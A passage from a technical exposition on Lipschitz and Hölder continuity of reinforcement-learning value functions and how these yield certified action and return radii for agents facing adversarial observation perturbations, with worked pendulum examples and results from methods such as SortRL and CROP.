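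In the running example, a policy with L_π = 0.1 gives c = 0.855 × 1.1 = 0.9405 and L_Q = 1/0.0595, or about 16.8. With L_π = 0.15, L_Q is already about 60. At L_π = 0.2, c is 1.026 and the condition fails. The condition holds only when L_π is below about 0.17, so the policy's action may change by at most about 0.17 units when the state changes by one.

### Optimal action values

Most agents with discrete actions have no finite L_π. If a left push and a right push are at distance 1 from each other, a deterministic policy that uses both on a connected state space will push in opposite directions at some pairs of states that are arbitrarily close together, so the ratio of action distance to state distance has no upper limit. Agents that work like classifiers are of this kind, so the formula with L_π gives no bound for them.

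The optimal action values Q* do not need a policy constant. They satisfy the same recursion, except that the value of a state is now V_n(s) = max_a Q_n(s, a). Let a be the best action at s. The maximum at ŝ is at least Q_n(ŝ, a), so

V_n(s) − V_n(ŝ) ≤ Q_n(s, a) − Q_n(ŝ, a) ≤ L_n · d(s, ŝ).

Exchanging s and ŝ gives the same bound in the other direction. Both terms in the middle use the same action, so no distance between actions appears, and V_n has constant L_n instead of L_n(1 + L_π). The recursion becomes L_{n+1} = L_r + γL_pL_n, and whenever γL_p is below 1,

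L_{Q*} = L_r / (1 − γL_p).

*Lipschitz MDPs* (2023), a chapter of course notes based on the papers by Hinderer and by Rachelson and Lagoudakis, proves both versions. In the running example, the constant for optimal action values is 1/0.145, or about 6.9. If two states are 0.1 apart, the optimal value of any given action differs between them by at most 0.69.

To interpret the formula, suppose one agent starts at s and acts optimally, while a second starts at ŝ and copies the first agent's actions. After t steps, one can pair their possible states so that the average distance between paired states is at most L_p^t · d(s, ŝ). Their expected rewards then differ by at most L_r times this bound, and the discounted differences sum to at most L_r · d(s, ŝ)/(1 − γL_p). The second agent could do better by choosing its own actions, so the optimal value at ŝ is at most this much lower than the optimal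 value at s.

An optimal policy over discrete actions switches between actions only at ties, where both have the same value, so its own value doesn't jump. A worse policy may switch where the values differ. Suppose a pendulum agent pushes right for small leans to the left but pushes left once the lean exceeds two degrees, and that at this point pushing right is worth 90 and pushing left is worth 60. The agent's value then drops by 30 across the threshold, so V_π isn't continuous there. The constant 6.9 therefore applies to Q*, the action values of an optimal agent, but not to Q_π for an imperfect agent with discrete actions or to a trained network's estimates of Q.

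Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Finite Reliability Representations*, prove the same formula for agents that cannot observe the state and instead keep a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states. Suppose that taking the same action from two beliefs leads to distributions over next beliefs that are at most β times as far apart as the original beliefs. If γβ is below 1, the optimal value of each action has Lipschitz constant L_r/(1 − γβ) in the belief. More sensor noise does not necessarily reduce β, because poorer observations can make the beliefs less stable, as Yoon and Kim point out.

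For finitely many hidden states, they also give a bound that needs no such condition. If no reward exceeds R_max in absolute value, the constant is R_max/(1 − γ) when the distance between beliefs is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The return of any fixed plan is an average over the hidden states, weighted by the belief, so it cannot change faster than this constant allows. But this distance, which is twice the total variation, again ignores how far apart the hidden states are.

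### When the condition fails

Maran and colleagues call the condition γL_p(1 + L_π) < 1 very demanding and often unrealistic. Designers usually choose γ close to 1. With γ = 0.99 and L_p = 1, for instance, L_π must stay below about 0.01, and a policy that reacts so little to the state can hardly control anything. An L_p below 1 would allow a larger L_π, but it would also mean that all states converge exponentially under the same sequence of actions.

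Two nearly upright pendulums, by contrast, can move apart even when they receive the same pushes. If each has a one-metre rod with all the mass at the end, some small differences in angle and speed grow by a factor of e^(0.05·√9.81), or about 1.17, per 0.05-second step. L_p is then at least 1.17 in any norm, and γL_p is at least 1.11 for γ = 0.95, so even the condition for optimal values fails.

Failure removes the guarantee, but Q may still be Lipschitz, as Rachelson and Lagoudakis stress. A small example shows both possibilities. Let the state be a number between −1 and 1, let the reward be s + a, and let the next state be 0.9(s + a), cut off at −1 and 1. This MDP has L_r = 1 and L_p = 0.9. If the policy is a = ks, its constant L_π is |k|. With γ = 0.95, and as long as the cut-off plays no part, Q_π has slope

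1 / (1 − 0.855(1 + k)).

For k = 0.1 the slope is 16.8, exactly the constant from the theorem. For k = 0.2 the agent pushes away from zero and each state leads to 1.08 times itself. Differences then grow faster than discounting shrinks them, so Q_π is infinitely steep at zero and has no Lipschitz constant. For k = −0.2 the agent pushes back toward zero, each state leads to 0.72 times itself, and the slope is only 3.2. The last two policies have the same L_π, because L_π measures how strongly the action responds to the state, not the direction of the response. The theorem has to cover the worse direction, so it gives no guarantee for k = −0.2, the sort of stabilizing policy a designer wants.

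In such a case, a bound on Q obtained directly is as good as the theoretical one, and Rachelson and Lagoudakis expect it to be better in practice. One can also work with the combined system of policy and environment, whose constant in the last example is 0.72 rather than 1.08.

A better proof could not remove the condition for Lipschitz MDPs in general. Maran and colleagues show this with an example that has states between −1 and 1 and a single action. The reward in state s is L_r·s, and the next state is L_p·s, cut off at −1 and 1. With L_r = 1, L_p = 1.15 and γ = 0.75, the value function has slope 7.27 at zero, the same as the theorem's constant. Raising γ to 0.9 makes γL_p equal to 1.035, and the slope at zero becomes unbounded. Because there is only one action, L_π is 0 and the irregularity comes from the dynamics alone.

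### Finite horizons and Hölder continuity

If the agent acts for only n steps, the sum L_r(1 + c + … + c^(n−1)) is finite, so the action values are Lipschitz for every c. *rho-POMDPs have Lipschitz-Continuous epsilon-Optimal Value Functions* extends this finite-horizon result to optimal values over beliefs, including problems whose reward depends on what the agent knows. But the Lipschitz constant L_n can become very large. For the policy with L_π = 0.2 in the running example, c is 1.026, and L_n is about 11 for 10 steps, 460 for 100 steps and 6,500 for 200 steps. Dividing by a constant as large as 6,500 usually makes the certified radius too small to be useful.

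A finite horizon also gives some information about the infinite one. If no reward exceeds R_max in size, the rewards after step n add at most γⁿR_max/(1 − γ) to the return in either direction. The action values at two states a distance d apart therefore differ by at most

L_n · d + 2γⁿR_max/(1 − γ).

For a fixed n, the second term does not vanish as the states approach each other. Using a longer horizon for closer states fixes this but gives a weaker form of continuity.

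A function f is Hölder continuous with exponent α, where 0 < α ≤ 1, if there is a number H such that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ H · d(x, y)^α for all x and y. With α = 1, this is the Lipschitz condition. On the interval from 0 to 1, √x is infinitely steep at zero, so it has no Lipschitz constant, but it is Hölder continuous with exponent ½.

Harder and Peitz derive the exponent for a fixed policy from a simple picture. Let L be the constant of the combined system of policy and environment, which is at most L_p(1 + L_π), and let D be the largest distance between any two states. After t steps, trajectories that started d apart are on average no more than L^t·d apart, and never more than D. If L exceeds 1, the first bound reaches D after ln(D/d)/ln L steps. By then discounting has reduced the weight of a reward to (d/D)^α, where

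α = ln(1/γ) / ln L.

All later steps together contribute at most a constant multiple of this weight. When L is below 1/γ, this exponent is above 1, the early steps dominate, and the value function is Lipschitz. When L is above 1/γ, the late steps dominate and the value function is Hölder continuous with exponent α. At L = 1/γ, the bound is proportional to d·(1 + ln(D/d)), so the value function is Hölder continuous with any exponent below 1.

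Maran and colleagues had earlier proved a version for action values. If L_p(1 + L_π) exceeds 1/γ and the state and action spaces have finite diameters that add up to D, then Q_π is Hölder continuous for every α strictly below ln(1/γ)/ln(L_p(1 + L_π)), with constant

H = L_r · D^(1−α) / (1 − γ(L_p(1 + L_π))^α).

This follows from the same recursion as before. Distances never exceed D, so a reward difference of at most L_r·d is also at most L_r·D^(1−α)·d^α. Each step now multiplies the Hölder constant by γ(L_p(1 + L_π))^α. Even if L_p(1 + L_π) is above 1, a small enough α brings its power close enough to 1 to keep this multiplier below 1 for any discount factor γ < 1.

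In the running example, the policy with L_π = 0.2 has L_p(1 + L_π) = 1.08 and a critical exponent of about 0.67. For D = 1 and α = 0.5, the formula gives H ≈ 79. In the one-action example with γ = 0.9, the critical exponent comes to about 0.75, although Maran and colleagues report 0.72.

Harder and Peitz's bound attains the critical exponent, and they show that it cannot be improved for linear rewards. For the same policy and D = 1, it limits the difference in V_π between states 0.001 apart to about 0.7, compared with about 2.7 for the bound of Maran and colleagues with α = 0.5.

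Some value functions are not differentiable at any point. Harder and Peitz cite the logistic map, in which a state x between 0 and 1 leads to 4x(1 − x), with reward x. Its value function has this property for any discount factor γ from ½ up to 1, and at γ = 0.8 its Hölder exponent is about 0.16. Adding Gaussian noise to the system makes the value function differentiable, which they illustrate with a standard deviation of only 0.01.

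A Hölder exponent changes the form of any radius derived from Q. With H·d^α in place of L·d, the margin argument for classifiers shows that the best action at a state with value gap Δ keeps its lead at any distance d for which 2H·d^α < Δ, or

d < (Δ / 2H)^(1/α).

With α = 1, this is the usual margin divided by twice the constant. With α = ½, the quotient is squared, so halving the gap divides the radius by four. For a gap of 1 and H = 79, the radius is then about 0.00004, and no other exponent gives more than about 0.00005. The policy with L_π = 0.1, which satisfies the Lipschitz condition, has a radius of about 0.03 for the same gap. Hölder continuity guarantees a positive radius, but in this example its certificate is about six hundred times smaller than the Lipschitz one.

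### Separating sensitivity to state from sensitivity to action

The definition of a Lipschitz MDP uses one constant L_p for changes in the state and in the action, so L_p has to be as large as the greater of the two effects. Over a short time step, a push may change the next state much less than the current state does. Separate constants allow for this:

K(p(· | s, a), p(· | ŝ, â)) ≤ L_p^s · d(s, ŝ) + L_p^a · d(a, â).

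When the agent follows π, a change in the state reaches the next state directly, at a rate of at most L_p^s, and through the agent's changed action, at a rate of at most L_p^a·L_π. The condition for a Lipschitz value function is then

γ(L_p^s + L_p^a·L_π) < 1.

This is weaker than the original requirement whenever L_p^a is smaller than L_p^s and the policy reacts to the state at all. With L_r^s and L_r^a for the corresponding reward constants, the same argument as before gives V_π the constant

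L_V = (L_r^s + L_r^a·L_π) / (1 − γ(L_p^s + L_p^a·L_π)),

and Q_π changes with the state at a rate of at most L_r^s + γL_p^s·L_V.

Suppose L_p^s = 0.9, as in the running example, L_p^a = 0.1, and both reward constants are 1. The policy with L_π = 0.2, which failed the original condition, now satisfies the new one because γ(0.9 + 0.02) = 0.874 is below 1. L_V is about 9.5, and the Lipschitz constant of Q_π with respect to the state is about 9.1. The new condition holds for L_π up to about 1.5, compared with 0.17 under the single constant.

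The split also makes the choice of units for actions irrelevant. Measuring pushes in grams of force instead of kilograms makes L_π a thousand times larger and L_p^a a thousand times smaller, so their product stays the same. The original condition depends on the units because it adds distances between actions to distances between states. For optimal action values, the constant is L_r^s/(1 − γL_p^s), which has no action terms, so there is no need to define a distance between a left push and a right push.

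Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL*, prove a matrix form of this condition for systems of many interacting agents. They want to know when distant agents have so little effect on one another that each can plan using only its neighbours. The matrix E^s records how much a change in one agent's state can alter each agent's next state while all actions stay fixed. E^a does the same for a change in one agent's action. Π(π) records how much each agent's choice of action depends on each agent's state. The influence of every agent on every other in one step is then at most the corresponding entry of E^s + E^a·Π(π), and repeated influence dies out if

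ρ(E^s + E^a·Π(π)) < 1,

where ρ is the spectral radius, the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue. With discounting, the rate of decay is γρ, so ρ needs only to be below 1/γ. For a single agent the matrices are single numbers, and the expression has the same form as L_p^s + L_p^a·L_π.

In their simplest example, agent 1's action completely determines agent 2's next state, so a test that considers only the environment gives the strongest possible coupling. But if agent 1's action probabilities change by at most 0.05 when its own state changes, then the influence of its state on agent 2 is also at most 0.05. A smoother policy can therefore make up for a sensitive environment, though Chakraborty and colleagues find that the smoothing lowers performance.

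The spectral radius is also a less strict test than the largest row sum, which earlier work used. Suppose two components each retain half of any disturbance, and the second also passes 0.9 of its disturbance to the first. The first row sums to 1.4, so the system fails the older test. But the first component passes nothing back to the second, so both eigenvalues are 0.5 and any disturbance eventually dies out.

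Chakraborty and colleagues measure all these influences in total variation on finite sets of states. Their theorem therefore cannot give a constant for a pendulum's angle or a camera image, where computing a radius requires distinguishing small changes from large ones. Using the matrix form there would require proving it again with Kantorovich distances for each coordinate of the state.

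## The per-state radius: value gap divided by twice the Lipschitz constant

Once the action values have a Lipschitz constant L_Q, the classifier's argument gives a radius around each state. Let a be the best action at s and b any other action. At a state ŝ a distance d away,

Q(ŝ, a) ≥ Q(s, a) − L_Q·d and Q(ŝ, b) ≤ Q(s, b) + L_Q·d.

Action a leads by at least the value gap Δ(s) at s, so at ŝ it still leads by at least Δ(s) − 2L_Q·d. This is positive whenever d is smaller than

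ρ(s) = Δ(s) / (2L_Q),

which Rachelson and Lagoudakis call the influence radius. At exactly this distance, the two actions may tie. Each part of the formula has a counterpart in the radius of a classifier:

| | Classifier | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Input | image x | state s |
| Choice | label with the highest score | action with the highest action value |
| Lead of the top choice | margin m(x) | value gap Δ(s) |
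| Limit on how fast each score changes | L, from the layers of the network | L_Q, from rewards, transitions and discounting |
| Radius | m(x)/(2L) | Δ(s)/(2L_Q) |
| What stays the same | the predicted label | the best action |

In the running example, the optimal action values have a Lipschitz constant of about 6.9. A value gap of 0.4 gives a radius of 0.4/13.8, or about 0.029. Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 while keeping the same gap reduces the radius to about 0.022, because differences in later rewards count for more.

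The larger classifier radius, with √2 in place of 2, does not apply here because the recursion for L_Q bounds each action value separately. Bounding the difference between two action values directly can still give a larger radius. If the reward depends only on the state, it cancels from the difference, which then changes at a rate of at most 2γL_pL_V, where L_V is the Lipschitz constant of the optimal state values. In the running example, L_V is also 6.9, so this bound is 11.8 instead of 13.8, and the radius grows to about 0.034.

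Rachelson and Lagoudakis state the theorem for Q_π, the action values of a policy π that they want to improve. The radius applies to the improved agent, which takes the action with the highest Q_π value, and this may differ from the action π takes. *Lipschitz MDPs* restates the theorem for an optimal policy but still uses a constant that contains L_π. With L_π = 0.1, that constant is 16.8 and the radius for a gap of 0.4 is 0.012. The constant of 6.9 also applies to an optimal policy and more than doubles the radius.

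### Moving the state and moving the observation

The original theorem applies to true states. If pushing right is clearly best when the pendulum leans two degrees to the left, it is also best when the pendulum actually leans slightly more. An observation attack changes only the reading of the pendulum's angle.

For an agent that takes the action with the highest exact value, the same inequality covers both cases. The agent treats the false observation ŝ as a state and compares the action values there. If ŝ lies within ρ(s) of the true state s, the best action a at s also has the highest value at ŝ. The agent therefore takes a, and the reward and next state follow from s and a as they would without the attack. If the values are those of an optimal agent, taking a in s has the expected return V*(s), so the attack causes no loss at that step. The influence radius is therefore a lower bound on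 this agent's action radius. An agent that chooses its actions in some other way has no such guarantee, because its choice can change even where the best action stays the same.

A deployed agent can compute the radius ρ(ŝ) at its observation ŝ. If ε is below ρ(ŝ), the best action at ŝ is also the best action at the true state s. However, the attack may have moved the observation to a state with a smaller value gap. The gap changes at a rate of at most 2L_Q, so ρ(ŝ) is at least ρ(s) − ε. If ρ(s) is 0.029, the agent can always confirm its choice when ε is below 0.0145. When ε is between 0.0145 and 0.029, the choice is still right, but the agent may be unable to confirm it.

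Li and colleagues prove, without assuming Lipschitz continuity, that almost every state without a tie for the best action has a ball around it in which the optimal action is constant. Their proof relies on continuity and gives no size for the ball, whereas a Lipschitz constant does.

### Localized Policy Iteration

Rachelson and Lagoudakis used the radius to save computation, not to resist attacks. Policy iteration improves a policy π by finding the best action under Q_π at each state. In a continuous state space, this is possible only at sampled states, and a sample alone does not show how far from that state the same action remains best. Their algorithm, Localized Policy Iteration, picks a state, simulates each action followed by π, and records the best action and its value gap. It then draws a ball of radius ρ(s) around the state and takes no more samples inside. Once the balls cover enough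 of the space, they and their recorded actions define the next policy. The algorithm processes states with large estimated gaps first because they have the largest balls.

The test was a simulated 2 kg pendulum on an 8 kg cart. Every 0.1 seconds the agent pushed the cart left, pushed it right or did nothing, and it received a penalty proportional to the pendulum's angle. The simulation had no noise, so one run per action was enough. The initial policy consisted of five balls and could not balance the pendulum. Each of the next five policies consisted of 8,000 balls and used the nearest ball's action in states that no ball covered. All five balanced the pendulum indefinitely from random starts near upright, and the last two closely resembled the known optimal policy.

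Rachelson and Lagoudakis, who describe computing L_Q as a possible bottleneck, did not compute it for this experiment. They replaced 1/(2L_Q) with a constant ρ₀ that they considered pessimistic. Their general method checks extra random states inside the balls and reduces ρ₀ if one of them has a different best action, but they switched this correction off here. Even with it on, the checks could show only that ρ₀ was too large and could not prove that it was small enough, so the 8,000 balls were useful guesses and not certificates.

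The formula for L_Q would have been hard to apply anyway, because it requires γL_p < 1. Small deviations of this pendulum from upright grow by a factor of about 1.5 per step, so γ would have to be below about 0.66.

For discrete actions, Rachelson and Lagoudakis suggest setting L_π to zero wherever the policy's action is locally constant, but this is not safe for every policy. Two nearby states may have the same action but lead to next states on opposite sides of a boundary where the policy switches actions. The value of a non-optimal policy can jump at that boundary, and Q_π then jumps between the original two states as well.

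### When the agent has only an estimate of Q

Suppose a network's estimate Q̂ differs from Q by at most η at every state and action. Let a now be the action with the highest estimate at s, and let Δ̂(s) be its lead over the second-highest. At an observation ŝ a distance d away,

Q̂(ŝ, a) ≥ Q(ŝ, a) − η ≥ Q(s, a) − L_Q·d − η ≥ Q̂(s, a) − L_Q·d − 2η.

By the same steps, the estimate for any other action can rise by at most L_Q·d + 2η. The agent therefore keeps its action as long as

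d < (Δ̂(s) − 4η) / (2L_Q).

With a measured gap of 0.4, the radius falls from 0.029 to about 0.0145 when η = 0.05, and there is no certificate when η = 0.1.

Estimation error also makes the radius in the true-state theorem larger than the radius guaranteed against observation attacks. The exact gap at s is at least Δ̂(s) − 2η, or 0.3 in this example, so a is the best action at every state within 0.3/13.8, or about 0.022, of s. If the agent observes a state between 0.0145 and 0.022 from s, a is still the best action for that state, but the agent may choose another because its estimates there have different errors. Within 0.0145, the agent still chooses a, which is also the best action there.

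This correction requires a bound on the largest error, while standard Q-learning reduces an average error over the states the agent visits. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* proves that a small average error is not enough. In the MDP constructed for the proof, some estimates with arbitrarily small average error choose a wrong action at very few states, yet almost every state has a harmful observation within ε. One can picture such an estimate as having very narrow spikes less than ε apart, where a wrong action has the highest estimated value. The spikes take up almost no volume, so they barely affect the average error or the agent's performance without an attack. But if the largest error is at most a small δ, the states with a harmful observation nearby have a volume of only about 2ε plus a term proportional to δ.

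The same paper trains a network to reduce an approximation of the largest error instead of the average error. On four Atari games, the network scored nearly the same with and without gradient-based attacks. These results support the diagnosis but do not provide a value of η for the formula.

Nobody can measure η directly when the optimal values are unknown. One can bound it through the equation that these values satisfy,

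Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′)].

If substituting Q̂ into the Bellman equation leaves its two sides at most b apart at every state and action, then the maximum error η of Q̂ satisfies η ≤ b + γη, so η ≤ b/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95, guaranteeing η ≤ 0.05 this way requires b to be at most 0.0025 at every state and action, including those the agent never visited in training.

A wider gap would leave more room for such errors. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) changes the Q-learning update rule to widen gaps while keeping an optimal policy optimal, and reports much better performance from agents that act on estimated values. However, the certified radius depends only on the ratio of the gap to the Lipschitz constant. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies both by ten and leaves the radius unchanged. The modified rule also produces values other than Q*, so a certificate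 based on them needs a separate Lipschitz constant.

### Using the network's own Lipschitz constant

A certificate can also be computed from the network alone, using a Lipschitz constant L̂ of its scores. The agent's choice then stays the same within a radius equal to the network's margin divided by 2L̂. This requires no conditions on L_p or γ and no knowledge of η. But the certificate guarantees only that the choice is stable, so a network that scores the worst action highest by a wide margin can also have a large radius.

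Brau and colleagues stress that a useful radius requires both a small Lipschitz constant and training that takes the margin into account. Nie and colleagues' method, SortRL, limits the constant through the network's design and increases the margin through training.

Each unit in a SortRL layer adds learned offsets to its inputs, takes absolute values and sorts them from largest to smallest. It then sums them with rapidly decreasing weights (0.7, 0.21, 0.063 and so on in the experiments). If no input changes by more than t, no sorted entry changes by more than t. The weights add up to less than 1, so the output cannot change by more than t. A stack of such layers therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the maximum norm, and half the margin is a certified radius. For an image with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a margin above 2/255 means the action stays the same if every pixel changes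 by at most one grey level.

These layers are difficult to train by trial and error. They produce only non-negative outputs, which accumulate from layer to layer unless the network subtracts their average. That average keeps shifting while an agent learns, because the agent keeps reaching different states. Nie and colleagues therefore first train an ordinary network as a teacher and record 50,000 state-action pairs from it for control tasks and 100,000 for video games. They then train the SortRL network to imitate the teacher, a process called distillation, with a growing emphasis on the margin. The resulting scores reflect how clearly the student ranks the teacher's action above the others, not expected return, so the margin does not show how much return a changed action would lose.

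Nie and colleagues tested the agents with projected gradient descent, an attack that adjusts the observation in small steps to make the agent change its action. The table compares SortRL with the standard deep Q-network (DQN) on four Atari games. The last column gives the share of actions certified at 1/255.

| Game | DQN, no attack | DQN, attack of 1/255 | SortRL, no attack | SortRL, attack of 5/255 | SortRL actions certified |
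|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.9 | 0 | 33.9 | 33.9 | 99.94% |
| RoadRunner | 43,390 | 0 | 43,697 | 40,905 | 99.98% |
| Pong | 21 | −21 | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,325.5 | 29.5 | 1,323.8 | 1,317.8 | 99.69% |

In RoadRunner, the best earlier method in this comparison scored 31,545 at 5/255. Under a stronger set of attacks in the same game, agents trained on attacks of gradually increasing strength beat SortRL at 5/255 and 10/255, but SortRL scored higher at 15/255, with 32,433 against 25,325. In two control tasks, LunarLander and MountainCar, SortRL did slightly worse than its teacher when there was no attack.

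The scores at 5/255 and above show how SortRL performed against particular attacks and are not guarantees. The certification rates are for 1/255 and for states the agent visited without an attack. For the video games, Nie and colleagues add two ordinary linear layers after the sorting layers, and the proof that the network has a Lipschitz constant of 1 does not cover them. To make these layers robust, the researchers use interval bounds, which track the range each value can take, but their formula for the certification rate still assumes a constant of 1 for the whole network.

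### From one state to a whole path

Suppose that transitions are deterministic and that the undisturbed agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_{T−1}. Let every perturbation be smaller than

r = min over t of ρ(s_t).

Then no perturbation changes an action, so the agent follows the same path and gets the same return as it would without an attack. The return radius from s₀ is therefore at least r for any tolerance, including zero. Any radius that guarantees the agent's action at each s_t can replace ρ(s_t) in this argument.

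This certificate needs a positive radius only at the T states on the path, so it can hold even if a state elsewhere has an action radius of zero. But a single uncertified state on the path breaks it. At SortRL's certification rate of 99.94% on Freeway, an average of 0.6 decisions in 1,000 are uncertified. If uncertified decisions occur independently, about 45% of 1,000-decision episodes contain at least one.

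*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) states the clean-path result for agents that average their action values over noisy copies of the observation, and extends it to attacks larger than r. In terms of the exact action values, an attack of size ε can make the agent choose b at state s only if b's value is within 2L_Q·ε of the best. One can therefore list every action an attack could cause at each state, follow all the resulting paths, and take the lowest return among them as a guarantee. This gives a useful bound where the clean-path certificate gives none, but the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Two possible actions at each of 20 steps produce about a million paths. *CROP* reduces the work by discarding branches that cannot affect the bound and reusing results for repeated states.

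In experiments on Pong, the certified radii rose and fell periodically during a game for every training method tested, so the low points determine how large an attack the clean path can withstand. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) splits the radius for a whole episode into radii for single steps and trains the agent to make them larger.

### Randomness and near-ties

If transitions are random, a certificate for one recorded path does not cover the next episode. A guarantee that no attack changes any action requires a positive lower bound on the radii of all states the undisturbed agent can reach. With Gaussian noise in the dynamics, these may include states where the values of the two best actions are arbitrarily close, in which case no positive lower bound exists.

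A weaker guarantee is still possible. If the agent runs once with the attack and once without it, using the same random draws for the environment, the two runs are identical until they reach a state with a radius of at most ε. Let p be the probability that an undisturbed episode contains such a state. The attack then changes nothing with probability at least 1 − p, so if returns lie between 0 and 100, it lowers the expected return by at most 100p. Estimating p doesn't require simulating any attacks. If 20 of 1,000 undisturbed episodes contain a state with too small a radius, the bound on the loss is about 2, plus an allowance for sampling error.

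How small p can be depends on how often the agent comes near a tie. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) bounds the probability of a gap below t by c·t^ζ, where c and ζ are constants. The share of states with an influence radius below ε is then at most c(2L_Q·ε)^ζ. A larger ζ means fewer near-ties.

Even if near-ties are rare, a long path is likely to include one. Suppose the gaps along a path of 200 states are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In the running example, a typical gap of 0.5 gives a radius of 0.036, but the smallest gap on the path is about 0.005 on average, which gives a radius of about 0.0004. The pendulum is harder because a successful agent stays close to a tie most of the time. Rachelson and Lagoudakis saw the same effect in their experiment, where many balls were tiny even deep inside regions with a single best action, because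 the actions there were almost equally good.

A path's radius also has an upper limit that a tighter Lipschitz constant cannot remove. If the agent takes different actions at two consecutive states, and the adversary can show any observation on the line between them, the smaller of the two radii is at most half the distance between the states. An agent that acts more often moves a shorter distance between decisions, so doubling the control rate of a pendulum that regularly needs pushes in both directions roughly halves this limit.

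The state with the smallest gap determines the minimum, even though the decision there matters least. As *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* points out, a small gap makes a wrong choice more likely but also less harmful. In the running example, a single state with a gap of 0.001 reduces the path's radius to about 0.00007, although choosing the second-best action there lowers an optimal agent's expected return by only 0.001 if no later attack succeeds.

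## The return radius: how much return an attacked agent can lose

A certificate for actions counts every change of action as a failure, so a single near-tie between actions can shrink a path's certified radius almost to zero. A certificate for return weighs each change by how much return is lost, so the agent may take many wrong actions as long as the total loss stays within the tolerance τ.

### Adding up the cost of wrong actions

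Suppose an attack ν makes the agent take the actions a₀, a₁, a₂, …, which lead it through the states s₀, s₁, s₂, …. The performance-difference identity, which Maran and colleagues credit to Kakade and Langford, is

V_π(s₀) − V_π∘ν(s₀) = E[ Σ_t γ^t · (V_π(s_t) − Q_π(s_t, a_t)) ],

where the expectation is over attacked episodes. Each term is the expected return the agent gives up by taking a_t once and then following π undisturbed. For example, suppose γ = 0.99 and the pendulum agent twice chooses a push worth 60 over a push worth 90, once at the start and once ten steps later. The total loss is 30 + 0.99¹⁰ · 30, or about 57. The second term starts from the state the pendulum has actually reached, so it does not count the damage from the first mistake again.

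The identity follows from summing γ^t · (V_π(s_t) − γV_π(s_{t+1})) over all steps. Neighbouring terms cancel and leave V_π(s₀). Subtracting the discounted rewards r_t of the attacked episode turns each term into γ^t · (V_π(s_t) − r_t − γV_π(s_{t+1})). The expected value of r_t + γV_π(s_{t+1}), given the state and action, is Q_π(s_t, a_t).

The identity holds without a Lipschitz assumption, even if the adversary remembers the past. If the adversary is memoryless, one can also swap the two policies and average over undisturbed episodes, using the action values of the agent under attack.

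### A greedy agent with discrete actions

Consider an agent that takes the action with the highest optimal value Q* at the state it observes. Let a be the best action at the true state s, and let b be the action the agent takes when it sees ŝ, at most ε away. Then

Q*(s, b) ≥ Q*(ŝ, b) − L_Qε ≥ Q*(ŝ, a) − L_Qε ≥ Q*(s, a) − 2L_Qε.

The middle step holds because the agent ranks b at least as high as a at ŝ. A wrong action therefore costs at most 2L_Qε, and by the identity the total loss is at most

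2L_Qε · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2L_Qε / (1 − γ).

The loss stays within τ for every ε up to

(1 − γ)τ / (2L_Q),

which is a certified return radius. In the running example, where γ = 0.95 and L_Q is about 6.9, a tolerance of 2 gives a radius of about 0.007. If the reward depends only on the state, the difference between two action values changes at a rate of at most 11.8 instead of 13.8, and the radius rises to about 0.0085. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no attack can cost more than 20, so the bound tells us nothing once ε exceeds about 0.07.

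The bound is tight for a given L_Q and γ. Suppose the state is a position x between −1 and 1, one action earns L·x and the other −L·x, and every transition leads to a point just below x = ε. The next state doesn't depend on the current state or action, so L_Q equals L. An adversary that reports positions lower by ε makes x look slightly negative, so the agent takes the wrong action and loses almost 2Lε at every step.

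The return bound follows from an older result about approximation. *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) tightened a theorem of Bertsekas and extended it to Q-learning. If an agent acts greedily on an estimate that differs from Q* by at most α everywhere, it loses at most 2α/(1 − γ) in return. *Upper bounds on policy loss*, a chapter of course notes, gives a short proof. An attacked agent in state s acts like an undisturbed agent whose estimate for s is Q*(ν(s), ·). This estimate is off by at most L_Qε, so the attacked agent loses at most 2L_Qε/(1 − γ).

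A related lemma in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) bounds the loss by 2γα/(1 − γ) for agents that look one step ahead using estimated state values with error at most α. It also covers agents that replace the expected return with certain measures of risk.

*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) applies Lipschitz continuity directly to observation attacks. Its agent picks the action with the highest worst-case value over all states within ε of the observation. The error in each update of the action values is at most 2εγ(l_r + l_p|S|R_max/(1 − γ)), where l_r and l_p are Lipschitz constants for rewards and transitions, R_max bounds the rewards and |S| is the number of states. Because of the factor |S|, this bound is infinite in a continuous state space.

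### Why near-ties do little harm

The formula for the return radius has no value gap term. An attack can change the agent's choice only where the gap is at most 2L_Qε, and then only to an action whose value is within 2L_Qε of the best. The return radius is therefore positive even from a state whose action radius is zero, such as the upright position of a pendulum.

This argument relies on the agent's ranking of actions being nearly right. Consider again the agent that switches at a lean of two degrees from a push worth 90 to a push worth 60. An arbitrarily small perturbation near two degrees can cost it 30. For an agent whose estimates differ from Q* by at most η, each step costs at most 2L_Qε + 2η relative to an optimal agent, and the certified return radius is

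((1 − γ)τ − 2η) / (2L_Q).

With τ = 2, an error of η = 0.02 reduces the radius from 0.007 to about 0.004, and an error of 0.05 leaves no certificate. The error has such a large effect because it may recur at every step.

The bound 2L_Qε/(1 − γ) charges the full cost at every step, although an attack can do harm only in states whose influence radius ρ(s) is at most ε. Let T be the first step at which an undisturbed agent with exact values reaches such a state. Until then the attack changes nothing, and from then on the general bound applies. The loss is therefore at most

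E[γ^T] · 2L_Qε / (1 − γ).

Undisturbed episodes are enough to estimate E[γ^T]. In the running example, the general bound for ε = 0.02 is about 5.5, which exceeds the tolerance of 2. If the agent never reaches a state with ρ(s) ≤ 0.02 before step 20, the factor γ^T is at most 0.36, so the bound falls to just under 2.

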